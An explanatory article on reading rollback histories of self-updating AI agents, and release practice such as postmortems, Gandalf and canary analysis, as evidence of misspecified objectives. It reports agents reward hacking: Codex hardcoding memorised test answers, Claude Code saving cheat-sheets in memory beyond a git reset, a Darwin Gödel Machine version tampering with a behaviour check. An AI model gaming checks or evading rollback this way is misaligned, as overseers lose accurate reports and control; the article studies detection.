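# Rollback histories as evidence of misspecified objectives in self-updating AI

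## What is a self-updating AI system, and what does its rollback history record?

A self-updating AI system is one whose own activity changes its code, instructions, memory or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in ways that carry over into later use. Most such systems propose a change, test it, and keep it only if the result is good. Occasionally a change passes the test and goes into use, but somebody later removes it. The rollback history records these events. Engineers keep it mainly to restore a working version. It may also be evidence about the system's goal, and the question here is whether it can show that a system has been getting steadily better at the wrong thing.

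Suppose the manager of a telephone help desk wants callers' problems solved, which is the intended objective. Because this is slow to measure, the manager tracks average call length instead, assuming that short calls mean solved problems. Call length is the proxy, the measured score that stands in for the intended objective. Each month the manager tries a new script for a week and adopts it if calls get shorter. This trial is the gate, the test that decides whether a proposed change is adopted. Under one new script, staff send callers to the website within the first minute. Calls get much shorter, so the script passes. Six weeks later, the manager notices the same people calling back three times and returns to the old script.

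That return is a rollback, which means going back to an earlier version after accepting a change. It is a late rollback because it was based on repeat calls, which the gate had not used as evidence. Repeat calls are an outside measure, meaning a measure of the intended objective that neither the gate nor the system's training uses. The website script is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy without achieving, or while harming, what the proxy was meant to measure. Reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it. A proxy is a misspecified objective if it rewards some changes that make things worse. Call length would be misspecified even if it rewarded a dozen good scripts and only one terrible one.

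Proxies in real systems have similar holes. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that edits its own code, and they ranked its versions by a utility that mixes benchmark score, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time affect the score only up to ten dollars and 300 seconds per problem. An agent that solves nothing, instantly and for free, gets 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, about the same as one that solves everything but spends ten dollars and almost 300 seconds on each problem. Under this formula, SICA could have kept its score while solving fewer problems more quickly and cheaply, but its success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

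### What an update changes

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that steer the model. Σ is usually called the harness. Anyone who may have to undo an update should consider memory separately from the rest of the harness.

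Changes to code and prompts are the easiest to undo. Both are text files that developers normally keep in git, a program that stores each saved state of a project as a "commit". Going back to an earlier commit restores the files exactly. SICA changes only its code and prompts, not its weights.

Memory and skills are notes and reusable instructions that an agent writes for its own later use. They are text, so they are easy to delete once someone knows they exist, but agents can store them where a rollback does not reach. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in loops that discarded failed changes by resetting the git repository. Twice, Claude runs saved cheat-sheets for "future runs on this repo" in the agent's own long-lived memory, which is outside the repository and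 so is unaffected by a reset. The notes had no effect only because the experimenters never reused a directory path. Such a note is a small example of an escaped effect, a consequence of a change that lies outside the state a rollback restores.

Weights are the hardest part of the system to roll back. A developer can reload a saved copy of the old weights (a checkpoint), but this removes everything the system has learned since then, good and bad. Nobody has a dependable way to remove a single lesson from billions of numbers. Checkpoints can also pile up quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shipped retrained weights as often as every five hours.

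### Keep or reset: autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published the plainest working example in March of that year, a small repository in which an AI agent runs machine-learning experiments overnight. Three files matter. A person writes `program.md`, the agent's instructions. The file `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the scoring code, and the agent must leave it alone. The file `train.py` defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The loop then goes like this:

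1. The agent edits `train.py` and commits the edit.
2. It trains the small model for five minutes by the clock.
3. It reads off one number, validation bits per byte: roughly, how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better.
4. If the number beats the best so far, the commit stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent resets to the previous commit.
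5. It adds a row to a log (commit, score, memory use, status, a short description) and starts again.

That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. Fortune (2026) credits the analyst Janakiram MSV with the name "the Karpathy Loop" and with summarizing the loop as one editable file, one metric and a fixed time limit.

The agent in autoresearch improves a separate small model, not itself, so autoresearch is not strictly self-updating. It is still relevant because systems that do change themselves use the same loop, and some of autoresearch's results are public. Its proxy is also easy to see. Karpathy notes that the five-minute budget steers the search towards the best model for one machine in that time, so a change that helps only in a long training run will tend to fail the gate.

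Karpathy's chart of one run shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, including a halved batch size and a deeper network. The site Garry's List reproduced the chart and was too generous in writing, "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded." In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a commenter pointed out that the last kept "improvement" changed the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed fixes the program's random draws, so changing it affects the luck of the run but not the method. Seed 137 did not help in another of Karpathy's runs, and neither did a 5% warmup, which the agent had also kept in the charted run.

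Suppose that none of the changes had any effect and that scores differed only by chance. The i-th experiment would then beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/i, so over 83 experiments the agent would keep an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83, or about four changes. The agent kept fifteen, so the run very probably found real gains, but the log does not show which of the fifteen they are. The AI company Prime Intellect observed agents facing this problem in about 100 similar runs. In 62 of them the agent measured the noise rather than relying on the figure in its instructions, and those runs cluster at the top of the results table. In 42, the agent also discovered that the same recipe with the same seed can score differently, because graphics chips are not perfectly repeatable.

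### The same loop on a harness: MiniMax M2.7

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described a longer loop of this kind when it announced its model M2.7. M2.7 worked without human help on an internal harness to improve a model's programming performance. In each of more than 100 rounds, it analysed failed attempts, planned a change, modified the harness code, ran the evaluations, compared the results and decided whether to keep the change or revert it. It found better sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is), wrote more specific workflow guidelines and added a detector for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on internal evaluation sets.

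The 30% figure is hard to interpret because MiniMax gives no starting score and no count of kept and reverted rounds. The internal evaluations also appear to be the same ones that decided which changes were kept, in which case the figure measures progress on the proxy. MiniMax also says that its internal harness collects feedback and builds evaluation sets for internal tasks on its own. A system that builds some of the evaluations that decide which changes are kept could end up with a misspecified objective even if no person chose a bad proxy.

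### One line or an archive

Autoresearch keeps only one current version at a time, and that version's lineage is the chain of accepted versions from which it descends. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a loop with the same commit-or-discard rule, points out that the rule forces greedy hill-climbing. Each change must bring an immediate improvement to be accepted, so a change that would only help two steps later is discarded.

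The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), drops that requirement. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps nearly every version in an archive. In each of 80 iterations, the DGM picks a parent from the archive. A version's chance of being picked rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent analyzes its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of itself. This child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

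The DGM went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. The ancestry of its best agent includes two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored below its parent. Autoresearch's rule would have rejected both children, so that agent would never have existed. Zhang and colleagues also compared the DGM with a variant that had no archive, and the DGM did better. That comparison is limited because the variant always built on its latest working version, however badly it scored. A keep-or-reset loop returns to its best version, which makes it a stronger baseline. SICA falls between the DGM and a keep-or-reset loop because it stores every version but always builds the next one from the best scorer so far. Its success rate on the SWE-bench sample fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, then reached 53% at iteration 14.

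The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps its versions in an archive, so there is almost nothing to roll back. A bad version stays in the archive, and no entry records when the search stopped using it. The absence of rollbacks in a DGM history is therefore not evidence that its objective is well specified, and the DGM's developers did find a version that had tampered with a check on its behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the DGM. In that system, the search favours versions whose descendants perform well, so a version's priority in the search can change long after it was tested.

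Some rollback histories contain no task scores. Ren and colleagues' system, ELITE, builds several variants of one parent and merges the parts that are compatible. It accepts the result if it passes fixed checks that the program works, and otherwise keeps the parent. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related but harder benchmark, ELITE rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the DGM.

### Four entries that look alike

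Logs tend to use a word like "reverted" for different kinds of events. The most common is a rejection, which discards a proposed change at the gate, before it is accepted. Autoresearch commits each change before measuring it, so it rejects a change with a git reset, which can be mistaken for a rollback. The reverted rounds in MiniMax's loop also appear to be rejections. A true rollback undoes a change that the gate had already accepted, because something has since altered that decision.

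A forward repair leaves the faulty change in place and adds a second change to fix it. Developers often prefer this when later work already depends on the faulty version. The log shows two acceptances and no reversal, so a count of rollbacks misses the fault.

The last kind is a change to the gate or the reward itself. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes an example in which a loop tuned the prompt that language models used to rate scientific texts. The fifth version reached a combined score of 0.81, but this was an artefact, because 98% of the ratings on the continuous scale sat at the exact midpoint of a band. At the ninth version, the researchers added validity checks that penalised midpoint ratings. The combined score dropped, while the share of ratings away from the midpoint rose from about 10% to 56%. The final prompt scored 0.763, so a plot of the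 combined score alone would make the system appear to peak at version five and then get worse.

The log below is an invented example from a customer-support agent that edits its own harness. The gate score is the percentage of test tickets that count as resolved.

| Proposal | Gate score | Decision | Later evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search twice before answering | 71 → 70 | Rejected | None | Score fell |
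| Quote the relevant policy in each reply | 71 → 74 | Accepted | Some replies break off mid-sentence | Long quotations overrun the length limit |
| Close a ticket after one hour of silence | 74 → 81 | Accepted; rolled back on day 19 | Twice as many customers reopen tickets | The test counts any closed ticket as resolved |
| Shorten the policy quotations | 74 → 75 | Accepted as a forward repair | Replies are complete again | Fixes the overlong quotations |
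| Count a ticket as resolved only if it stays closed for a week | 75 → 66 | Gate changed | None; the agent stayed the same | The old test had passed early closing |

Without the table's last two columns, the one-hour rule would look like the best change, its removal would have no explanation, and the stricter definition of "resolved" would look like a disaster.

### What score and decision leave out

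An ordinary log, with a score and a decision for each change, may well not show that a system is pursuing the wrong objective, because both come from the proxy. Any change that raises the proxy gets a good score and is marked "accepted", whether it is harmful or good.

In an experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, agents wrote software to match noisy transcripts of Quran recitation to the right verses, and the loop kept a change only if the error score fell. Over three runs, Codex kept 24 of 30 changes, 14 of 16 and 21 of 22, while Claude Code kept 9 of 13, 10 of 12 and 11 of 13. The acceptance rates overlap, but Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude's (0.007 against 0.078), so Codex looks much better on the log alone. However, the final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. Many of these numbers were memorised answers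 to individual test items, which the scoring script had been printing after each miss. The researchers established this by counting six-digit strings in the finished code, since the scores could not show it.

Codex's work had value despite the hardcoding, so a history that records reward hacking can also contain a good algorithm. In a second study, the researchers held back test data, hid the expected answers, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoded answers disappeared. On the unseen recordings, Codex's new programs had a lower error than Claude's at finding and splitting verses (0.085 against 0.121), although one of them also mistook ordinary speech for recitation.

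Even the decision column needs to be read with care. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) keeps an append-only log, so accepted, discarded and crashed attempts all stay visible. This is better than most logs, but the agent assigns the verdicts itself. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that single-score loops game their metric by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. One of its remedies is to record the prediction and outcome of each experiment on a card that nobody can edit afterwards. The card helps because a score that jumps for a reason nobody predicted is worth a second look. But if the agent had correctly predicted that the one-hour rule would raise the score to 81, the card would not have exposed the problem, and somebody would still have had to count the reopened tickets.

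## What do outages caused by software changes teach about reading a change history?

Companies that run large online services kept change histories long before any AI system edited its own code. The engineers who look after these services practise site reliability engineering, which began at Google in 2003 when a software engineer redesigned an operations team's work around writing software. They automate releases, watch for faults and write a postmortem, a report on what went wrong, after each significant incident. Google's *Introduction* to the field gives a rule of thumb that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. Site reliability engineers therefore release changes in stages and roll them back quickly if something breaks.

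### Triggers and root causes

Google's standard postmortem form asks for both a trigger, the event that set off the outage, and a root cause, the underlying weakness that made the outage possible. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down the triggers in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Binary push (a new version of a program) | 37% |
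| Configuration push (new settings for a program) | 31% |
| A shift in how users behave | 9% |
| Trouble in a data-processing pipeline | 6% |
| A change involving a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Problems with managing capacity | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The two kinds of push add up to 68%, close to the rule of thumb, although both figures come from Google and so are hardly independent. A separate table gives the top five root causes:

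| Root cause | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Software | 41.35% |
| Development process failure | 20.23% |
| Complex system behaviours | 16.90% |
| Deployment planning | 6.74% |
| Network failure | 2.75% |

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a payments outage in March 2022 that illustrates the difference. Engineers at Google removed a field from a database after deleting every use of it from the code. This should have been safe, but one part of the system released new versions slowly, so the live system was still running old code that needed the field. Customers could not complete transactions, and a Pokémon GO event had to move to another day. Walcer and colleagues call the removal of the field "the cause", but they draw their lesson from the slow releases. In the terms of the postmortem form, the removal was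 the trigger and the slow release schedule was the root cause. Putting the field back would have restored payments, but the next deletion would have carried the same risk.

A rollback that ends an outage is good evidence about the trigger but much weaker evidence about the root cause, partly because engineers may not yet know the cause when they roll back. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that they "roll back first and diagnose afterward", since users are waiting. An entry written at the time of the rollback therefore records which change someone suspected, and engineers add the explanation later, if at all.

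A misspecified objective would be a root cause. At the help desk, the website script triggered the repeat calls, but it passed its trial because the manager was measuring call length. If the manager goes back to the old script but still judges scripts by call length, next month's script can pass the same way and cause repeat calls again. None of Google's five categories is a wrongly chosen target. The closest is probably "development process failure", since a gate is part of the development process.

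### A share of outages is not a risk per change

The 70% figure is easy to misread as meaning that changes are dangerous. It says what fraction of outages come from changes, not what fraction of changes lead to outages. Suppose two services each have ten outages a month, and changes trigger seven of the ten:

- The first service makes 2,000 changes a month, so its risk is 7/2,000, or 0.35% per change.
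- The second makes 20 changes a month, so its risk is 7/20, or 35% per change.

Changes cause 70% of outages at both services, but the risk per change differs by a factor of a hundred. That share can also rise while the risk per change stays the same. If the first service bought better hardware and eliminated the three outages unrelated to changes, its share would rise to 100%.

Seven late rollbacks in a self-updating system likewise mean little without the number of accepted changes they came from. That number depends on what counts as a change. In companies with separate development and operations teams, operations often tried to prevent outages by adding launch reviews. According to Google, developers then learned to make fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". A history of launches at such a company would make the product look more stable, even though developers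 had only renamed some of the changes.

### Change failure rate, with and without AI

The usual measure of risk per change is the change failure rate, which is the number of failed deployments divided by the number of all deployments. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, made it standard. In 2024, DORA added the rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, explains that the change failure rate had behaved like an outlier among DORA's measures and that the rework rate is another indicator of instability. The rework rate would also count many of the forward repairs that a tally of rollbacks misses.

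For a self-updating system, the natural equivalent of the change failure rate is the share of accepted changes that later needed a rollback or a repair. Rejected changes are not counted. The result depends heavily on whether anyone looks for failures after acceptance. Autoresearch, for instance, never revisits a change it has kept, so the rate for Karpathy's charted run is zero, even though the kept changes include a lucky random seed.

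Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, write that DORA's latest annual survey, from 2025, covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals, and they summarise its main finding as AI amplifying a team's existing strengths or weaknesses. InfoQ (2026) reports that AI use was associated with better code quality and individual effectiveness, but also with more instability in software delivery. The results cannot be converted into a failure rate because DORA expressed the effects in standard deviations, as its lead, Nathen Harvey, explained to TechTarget.

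*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a later report from Google's DORA, includes a sample calculator for estimating what AI tools are worth to a company. In the example, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which costs it $344,000 in downtime. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for the example, not DORA's measurements of how AI affects software.

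The number of failures depends on how many changes a team ships as well as how risky each one is. A team that ships 100 changes a month at a 5% failure rate has five failures. If AI helps it ship 200 changes and the rate rises to 6%, it has twelve. Five of the seven extra failures come from the volume alone. Spotify's volume has grown this fast, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company had to revise its testing and rollback capacity as a result. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* attributes the strain on quality to the pace of change, not to poor AI-written code.

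Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, analyzed two years of data from 22,000 developers. It reports that with high AI adoption, production incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. Because this is a rate per change, a faster pace of changes alone should not raise it unless the changes also become larger or interfere with each other more. This is the most alarming figure available, and it comes from a vendor whose customers are worried about this problem. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways that affect incidents.

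Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, are more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026 and finds that success rates on the main branch, the shared copy of a project's code, have recovered from a five-year low. The two findings are compatible because a successful workflow means that a change passed its automated checks, whereas an incident is trouble that appeared after release. A self-updating system could show the same combination, with more and more changes passing its checks while evidence against them accumulates later. Neither figure measures how often teams roll back AI-written changes, or why.

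### Assigning blame when changes overlap

All these rates depend on somebody being able to tell which change caused a failure. This was hard at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, because by 2020 it was starting more than 300 deployments a day, or one every 4.8 minutes on average, so almost any fault would begin shortly after some deployment. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to decide which deployment, if any, to blame.

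Gandalf combines failure signals (crashes, reboots, failed requests) and performance data with a record of which component went onto which machine and when. It then works through these steps:

1. **Find unusual faults.** Gandalf groups similar error messages together and forecasts how often each type should occur, based on the previous 30 days. It flags a type whose count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
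2. **Count votes and vetoes.** Each fault is a vote for blaming every component that reached that machine before the fault, and a veto against blaming every component that arrived afterwards. A component cannot have caused a fault that was there first.
3. **Score the timing.** Gandalf counts the votes in four windows after deployment: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period so far. It counts vetoes in a single 72-hour window.
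4. **Check the location.** Of all the machines with the fault, Gandalf calculates the share that showed it during the component's deployment. If this share is below 0.8, it drops the suspicion.
5. **Pick a suspect.** It blames the component with the highest timing score, after reducing the scores of older deployments.
6. **Decide.** A classifier trained on past cases considers how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. If the damage is large enough, Gandalf stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the team responsible.

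The timing score in step 3 is

S = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

where Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i, B is the number of vetoes and the weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that faults soon after a deployment count most. The formula applies only where votes outnumber vetoes. Suppose that 20 faults occur within an hour of deploying component X, and only one occurred beforehand. The first term, before weighting, is log(20/2), or about 2.3. If component Y also has 20 faults in the hour after deployment but had 15 beforehand, the term is log(6/16), or about −1.0. Y mostly arrived on machines that were already failing.

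Gandalf runs a fast and a slow version of this analysis. The fast one looks at the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow one takes about three hours and looks across 30 days, which helps catch faults that take time to appear. One network update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after it arrived because its upgrade script had missed a hardware revision. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update even though many others were under way on the same clusters.

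Li and colleagues report that, over eight months in 2018, 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms about software on the machines that host customers' workloads were correct (its precision). They put recall, the share of bad rollouts that Gandalf caught, at 100%, in the sense that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf could have missed rollouts that did less harm without lowering this figure.

For the services that manage those machines, the reported precision was 94.9% and the reported recall was 99.8%, but the recall looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. By the usual definition, its recall is 37/(37 + 2), or 94.9%. The reported figure is probably the share of all 1,200 or so deployments that passed without a missed problem, since 1,198/1,200 is 99.8%. Gandalf is still very good, but it missed about one bad rollout in 20, rather than the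 one in 500 that a recall of 99.8% would imply.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The location check and the reduction for older deployments mattered most for precision. Without that reduction, Gandalf kept attributing new faults to old rollouts, and precision fell by 58.8%. Removing the vetoes lowered it by only 8.7%. With hundreds of candidate changes, timing alone is therefore a poor guide to which one was at fault.

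Even a correct attribution may identify only what triggered a failure, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, a faulty update to a software agent deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until an update to a customer's operating system tried to access the missing folder. Gandalf attributed the faults to the second update. People can also wrongly rule out an update as the cause. When Gandalf stopped one rollout, the team responsible insisted from experience that the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that it was at fault. If nobody had investigated further, the history might well have recorded the first warning as a false alarm.

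A self-updating agent with a single lineage is a harder case than Azure. Gandalf's location check relies on comparing machines that have a change with machines that don't. If every copy of an agent moves to each new version at once, that comparison is impossible unless the developers keep the old version running somewhere. Delay also makes a bad change harder to trace. In the invented support-agent log, the one-hour ticket rule lasted 19 days before the rollback. A system that shipped new weights every five hours, as Cursor has at its fastest, would go through about 90 versions in that time.

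Engineers who find the change that caused an outage may still decide not to roll it back. In a fast-moving codebase, returning to the last good version can also remove security patches and bug fixes made since then. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" in *AI in SRE*. They expect it to get worse as AI increases the number of changes, and they recommend switching off the faulty feature or quickly generating a targeted fix instead. A history with few rollbacks may therefore come from a system that rarely fails, or from one that changes too fast for rollback to be practical.

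### Who decides what counts as a failure

The argument so far assumes that people can recognise an outage. In SRE, they can because they set a target for the service separately from any particular change. Google treats the choice of target as a product question that depends on how much downtime users will tolerate and what alternatives they have. A service with a 99.99% availability target has an "error budget" of 0.01%, or about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month. An outage counts against the budget even if the feature that caused it scored well in testing. If outages use up the budget, the team stops making changes, apart from urgent fixes, until some of the budget is restored or the month ends.

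A self-updating system may have no such target. The proxy that selected a change may also be the only measure anyone monitors afterwards. If so, a harmful change that raises the proxy never registers as a failure. As a partial remedy for AI-written software, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend isolating the AI that writes the code from the AI that defines its tests. User complaints can also serve as an outside measure. Google's Detectr tool searches support requests and social media for signs of outages that the company's ordinary monitoring has missed.

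Separating the target from the change is not enough if the target measures the wrong thing. The help desk could have met a 99.99% availability target throughout the six weeks of the website script, because staff were answering every call. A dashboard built on the support agent's original test would have shown the one-hour rule as an improvement the whole time the rule was in use.

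## How does a canary decide, and which faults can it not see?

Engineers can tell much more easily whether a change caused a fault if some machines never received the change. They can arrange this in advance with a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* describes as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because poisonous gas overcame them first. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and engineers can withdraw it before it reaches everyone else.

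### Running a canary

Engineers start by choosing who gets the new version. The group must be large enough, and the trial long enough, to represent normal use. For example, a trial run when traffic is low will miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Google also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A system that follows this advice and updates itself five times a day can give each canary at most 4.8 hours on average.

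The old and new versions then run side by side. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes this process in Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix. A small share of traffic, such as 1%, goes to the new version and to a freshly started copy of the old one, called the baseline. The copy must be fresh because a program that has run for weeks already holds frequently used data in memory. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, lists this among the differences that can skew a comparison. Comparing the whole service before and after the change needs no second copy, but it is riskier. After a Monday release, for example, it might compare a working day with a weekend.

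Google recommends ranking a canary's metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, then keeping the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. For a simple web service, the best are error codes and response times. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming users, and engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary.

Finally, a program compares the metrics, and the release either proceeds, waits for a person to decide, or goes back to the old version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses the same three outcomes for applications built on language models.

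*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adapts the canary to agents that write their own updates. An update must pass statistical and governance checks, then run with limited traffic or permissions, before it becomes permanent. If the agent keeps adapting during the canary, each resulting version normally counts as a new candidate, because otherwise the version put into full use would not be the one tested. The paper recommends a record that includes the identity of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of exposure, the metric values and the reason for any rollback. A log like autoresearch's, with one score and a status for each change, contains much less information.

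Engineers call withdrawing a failed canary a rollback, but when the canary is the last test in the gate, the withdrawal is closer to a rejection than to a late rollback.

### What the tools compute

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's system of that name, CAS, which was then evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Each CAS check compares one metric, such as the crash rate, between the canary and a control group on the old version, and the canary fails if any check fails. Users can choose a standard statistical test for the comparison, such as Student's t-test, which measures whether the gap between two averages is large compared with the scatter in the data. They can also choose rules that imitate how a person would compare two graphs.

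CAS returns only "pass" or "fail", or "none" if it could not reach a verdict. Its developers deliberately left out confidence scores so that other tools would not have to interpret them. A history of these verdicts therefore doesn't show whether a pass was narrow or easy.

CAS also learns which checks usually fail for similar changes and disregards those failures. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS will eventually treat the danger as normal. Even without this learning, a harmful change that a canary catches 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once if an agent proposes it five times.

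Kayenta's standard method uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the readings, so a few extreme values have little influence. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* gives the details (Spinnaker is the release software that Kayenta plugs into):

1. Kayenta estimates the typical difference between canary and baseline readings, with a 98% confidence interval.
2. It ignores the difference unless the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band, which extends a quarter of the estimate on either side of zero. If the canary is an estimated 20 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −5 to +5. An interval from 8 to 32 counts as a real difference, but one from 2 to 38 does not.
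3. It checks that the difference is in a direction the user wants to catch and is larger than the user allows.
4. It gives each group of metrics a score, the percentage that passed, and takes a weighted average of the groups.

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests passing a canary that scores at least 95 and treating one between 75 and 95 as marginal. Suppose error metrics make up 60% of the score and five response-time metrics share the other 40%. If one response-time metric fails and all the other metrics pass, the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, which is marginal, so a person has to decide. Users can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough failure on it reduces the total to zero.

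Noise and missing data tend to help a canary pass. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses are 23% slower, more than the 20% allowed, but the canary passes because the readings vary too much. A group of metrics with no data gets an effective score of 100, although the canary fails if at least half of all its metrics have no data.

### Traffic and false alarms

Suppose that 1.0% of requests fail under the old version and 1.2% under the new one. The engineers want an 80% chance of detecting this rise (the test's power), and they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (its significance level). The number of independent requests that each version must handle is approximately

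n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012, the answer is about 43,000. It depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Rise in failure rate | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

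For a service with 1,000 requests a second, a canary with 1% of the traffic receives the 43,000 requests it needs in 72 minutes. A support agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day would take 43 days to handle that many with each version, even if it split the tickets equally. If that agent updated itself five times a day, each version would handle only about 200 tickets per canary, with two expected failures under the old version and 2.4 under the new one. Its history would consist mostly of accepted changes, with nothing to distinguish the harmful ones from the rest.

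A canary can also raise false alarms, which roll back harmless updates. If harmless updates fail the canary 5% of the time, a system with five updates a day will have about one needless rollback every four days. Suppose ten of the 150 updates in a 30-day month are harmful and the canary catches eight of them. It will also stop about seven of the 140 harmless ones, so nearly half of the 15 rollbacks will be of harmless updates. The 5% rate has to apply to the canary as a whole, because a canary that tested twelve independent metrics at 5% each, and failed if any of them did, would raise a false alarm 46% of the time.

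Engineers can measure this noise with an A/A test, which runs the same version in both groups. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, expect about 5% of these tests to fail at the usual significance level. This is more realistic than Davidovich and Chamley's claim that a canary should always pass an A/A test. Engineers can use the failure rate to estimate roughly how many entries in a rollback history are noise.

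Checking a canary repeatedly as results arrive makes false alarms more likely, because an ordinary test allows for only one look at the data. Early results are also erratic. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the finished experiment. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents tests that keep the false-alarm rate under control however often engineers look, and includes two case studies from Netflix.

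Agents with little traffic can compare versions on a fixed set of tasks before any canary. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a gate that counts the tasks a change fixes and breaks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit to an agent's instructions only if its wins reliably outnumber its losses. If an edit fixes eight tasks and breaks five, a simple gate would keep it because the score rises, but thirteen coin tosses would give at least eight heads 29% of the time. The stricter test lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 combinations of benchmark and model, in one case from 36.5% to zero. It makes the gate less likely to accept an edit that raises the score by chance, but it still relies on the same score.

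### What a canary misses

Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley. This is a good result for a routine precaution, but three quarters of incidents remain, and canaries are particularly likely to miss some kinds of harm.

**Slow harms.** A canary that lasts 4.8 hours cannot detect harm that takes a week to appear. In the invented support-agent log, customers were still reopening tickets long after the one-hour rule had passed its test. The damage can also outlast the change that caused it. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave one group of users a very bad experience, and three months later the group's behaviour had not fully recovered. Using the same group for another experiment could therefore distort the new result. Keeping a comparison group on an old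 version for months can reveal some slow harms, but it also withholds good changes from those users.

A canary can miss rare harms. If a new version does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a canary of 43,000 conversations has a 65% chance of containing no such case. It would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single case might still look like bad luck. After full release, a service with a million conversations a day would have about ten cases a day.

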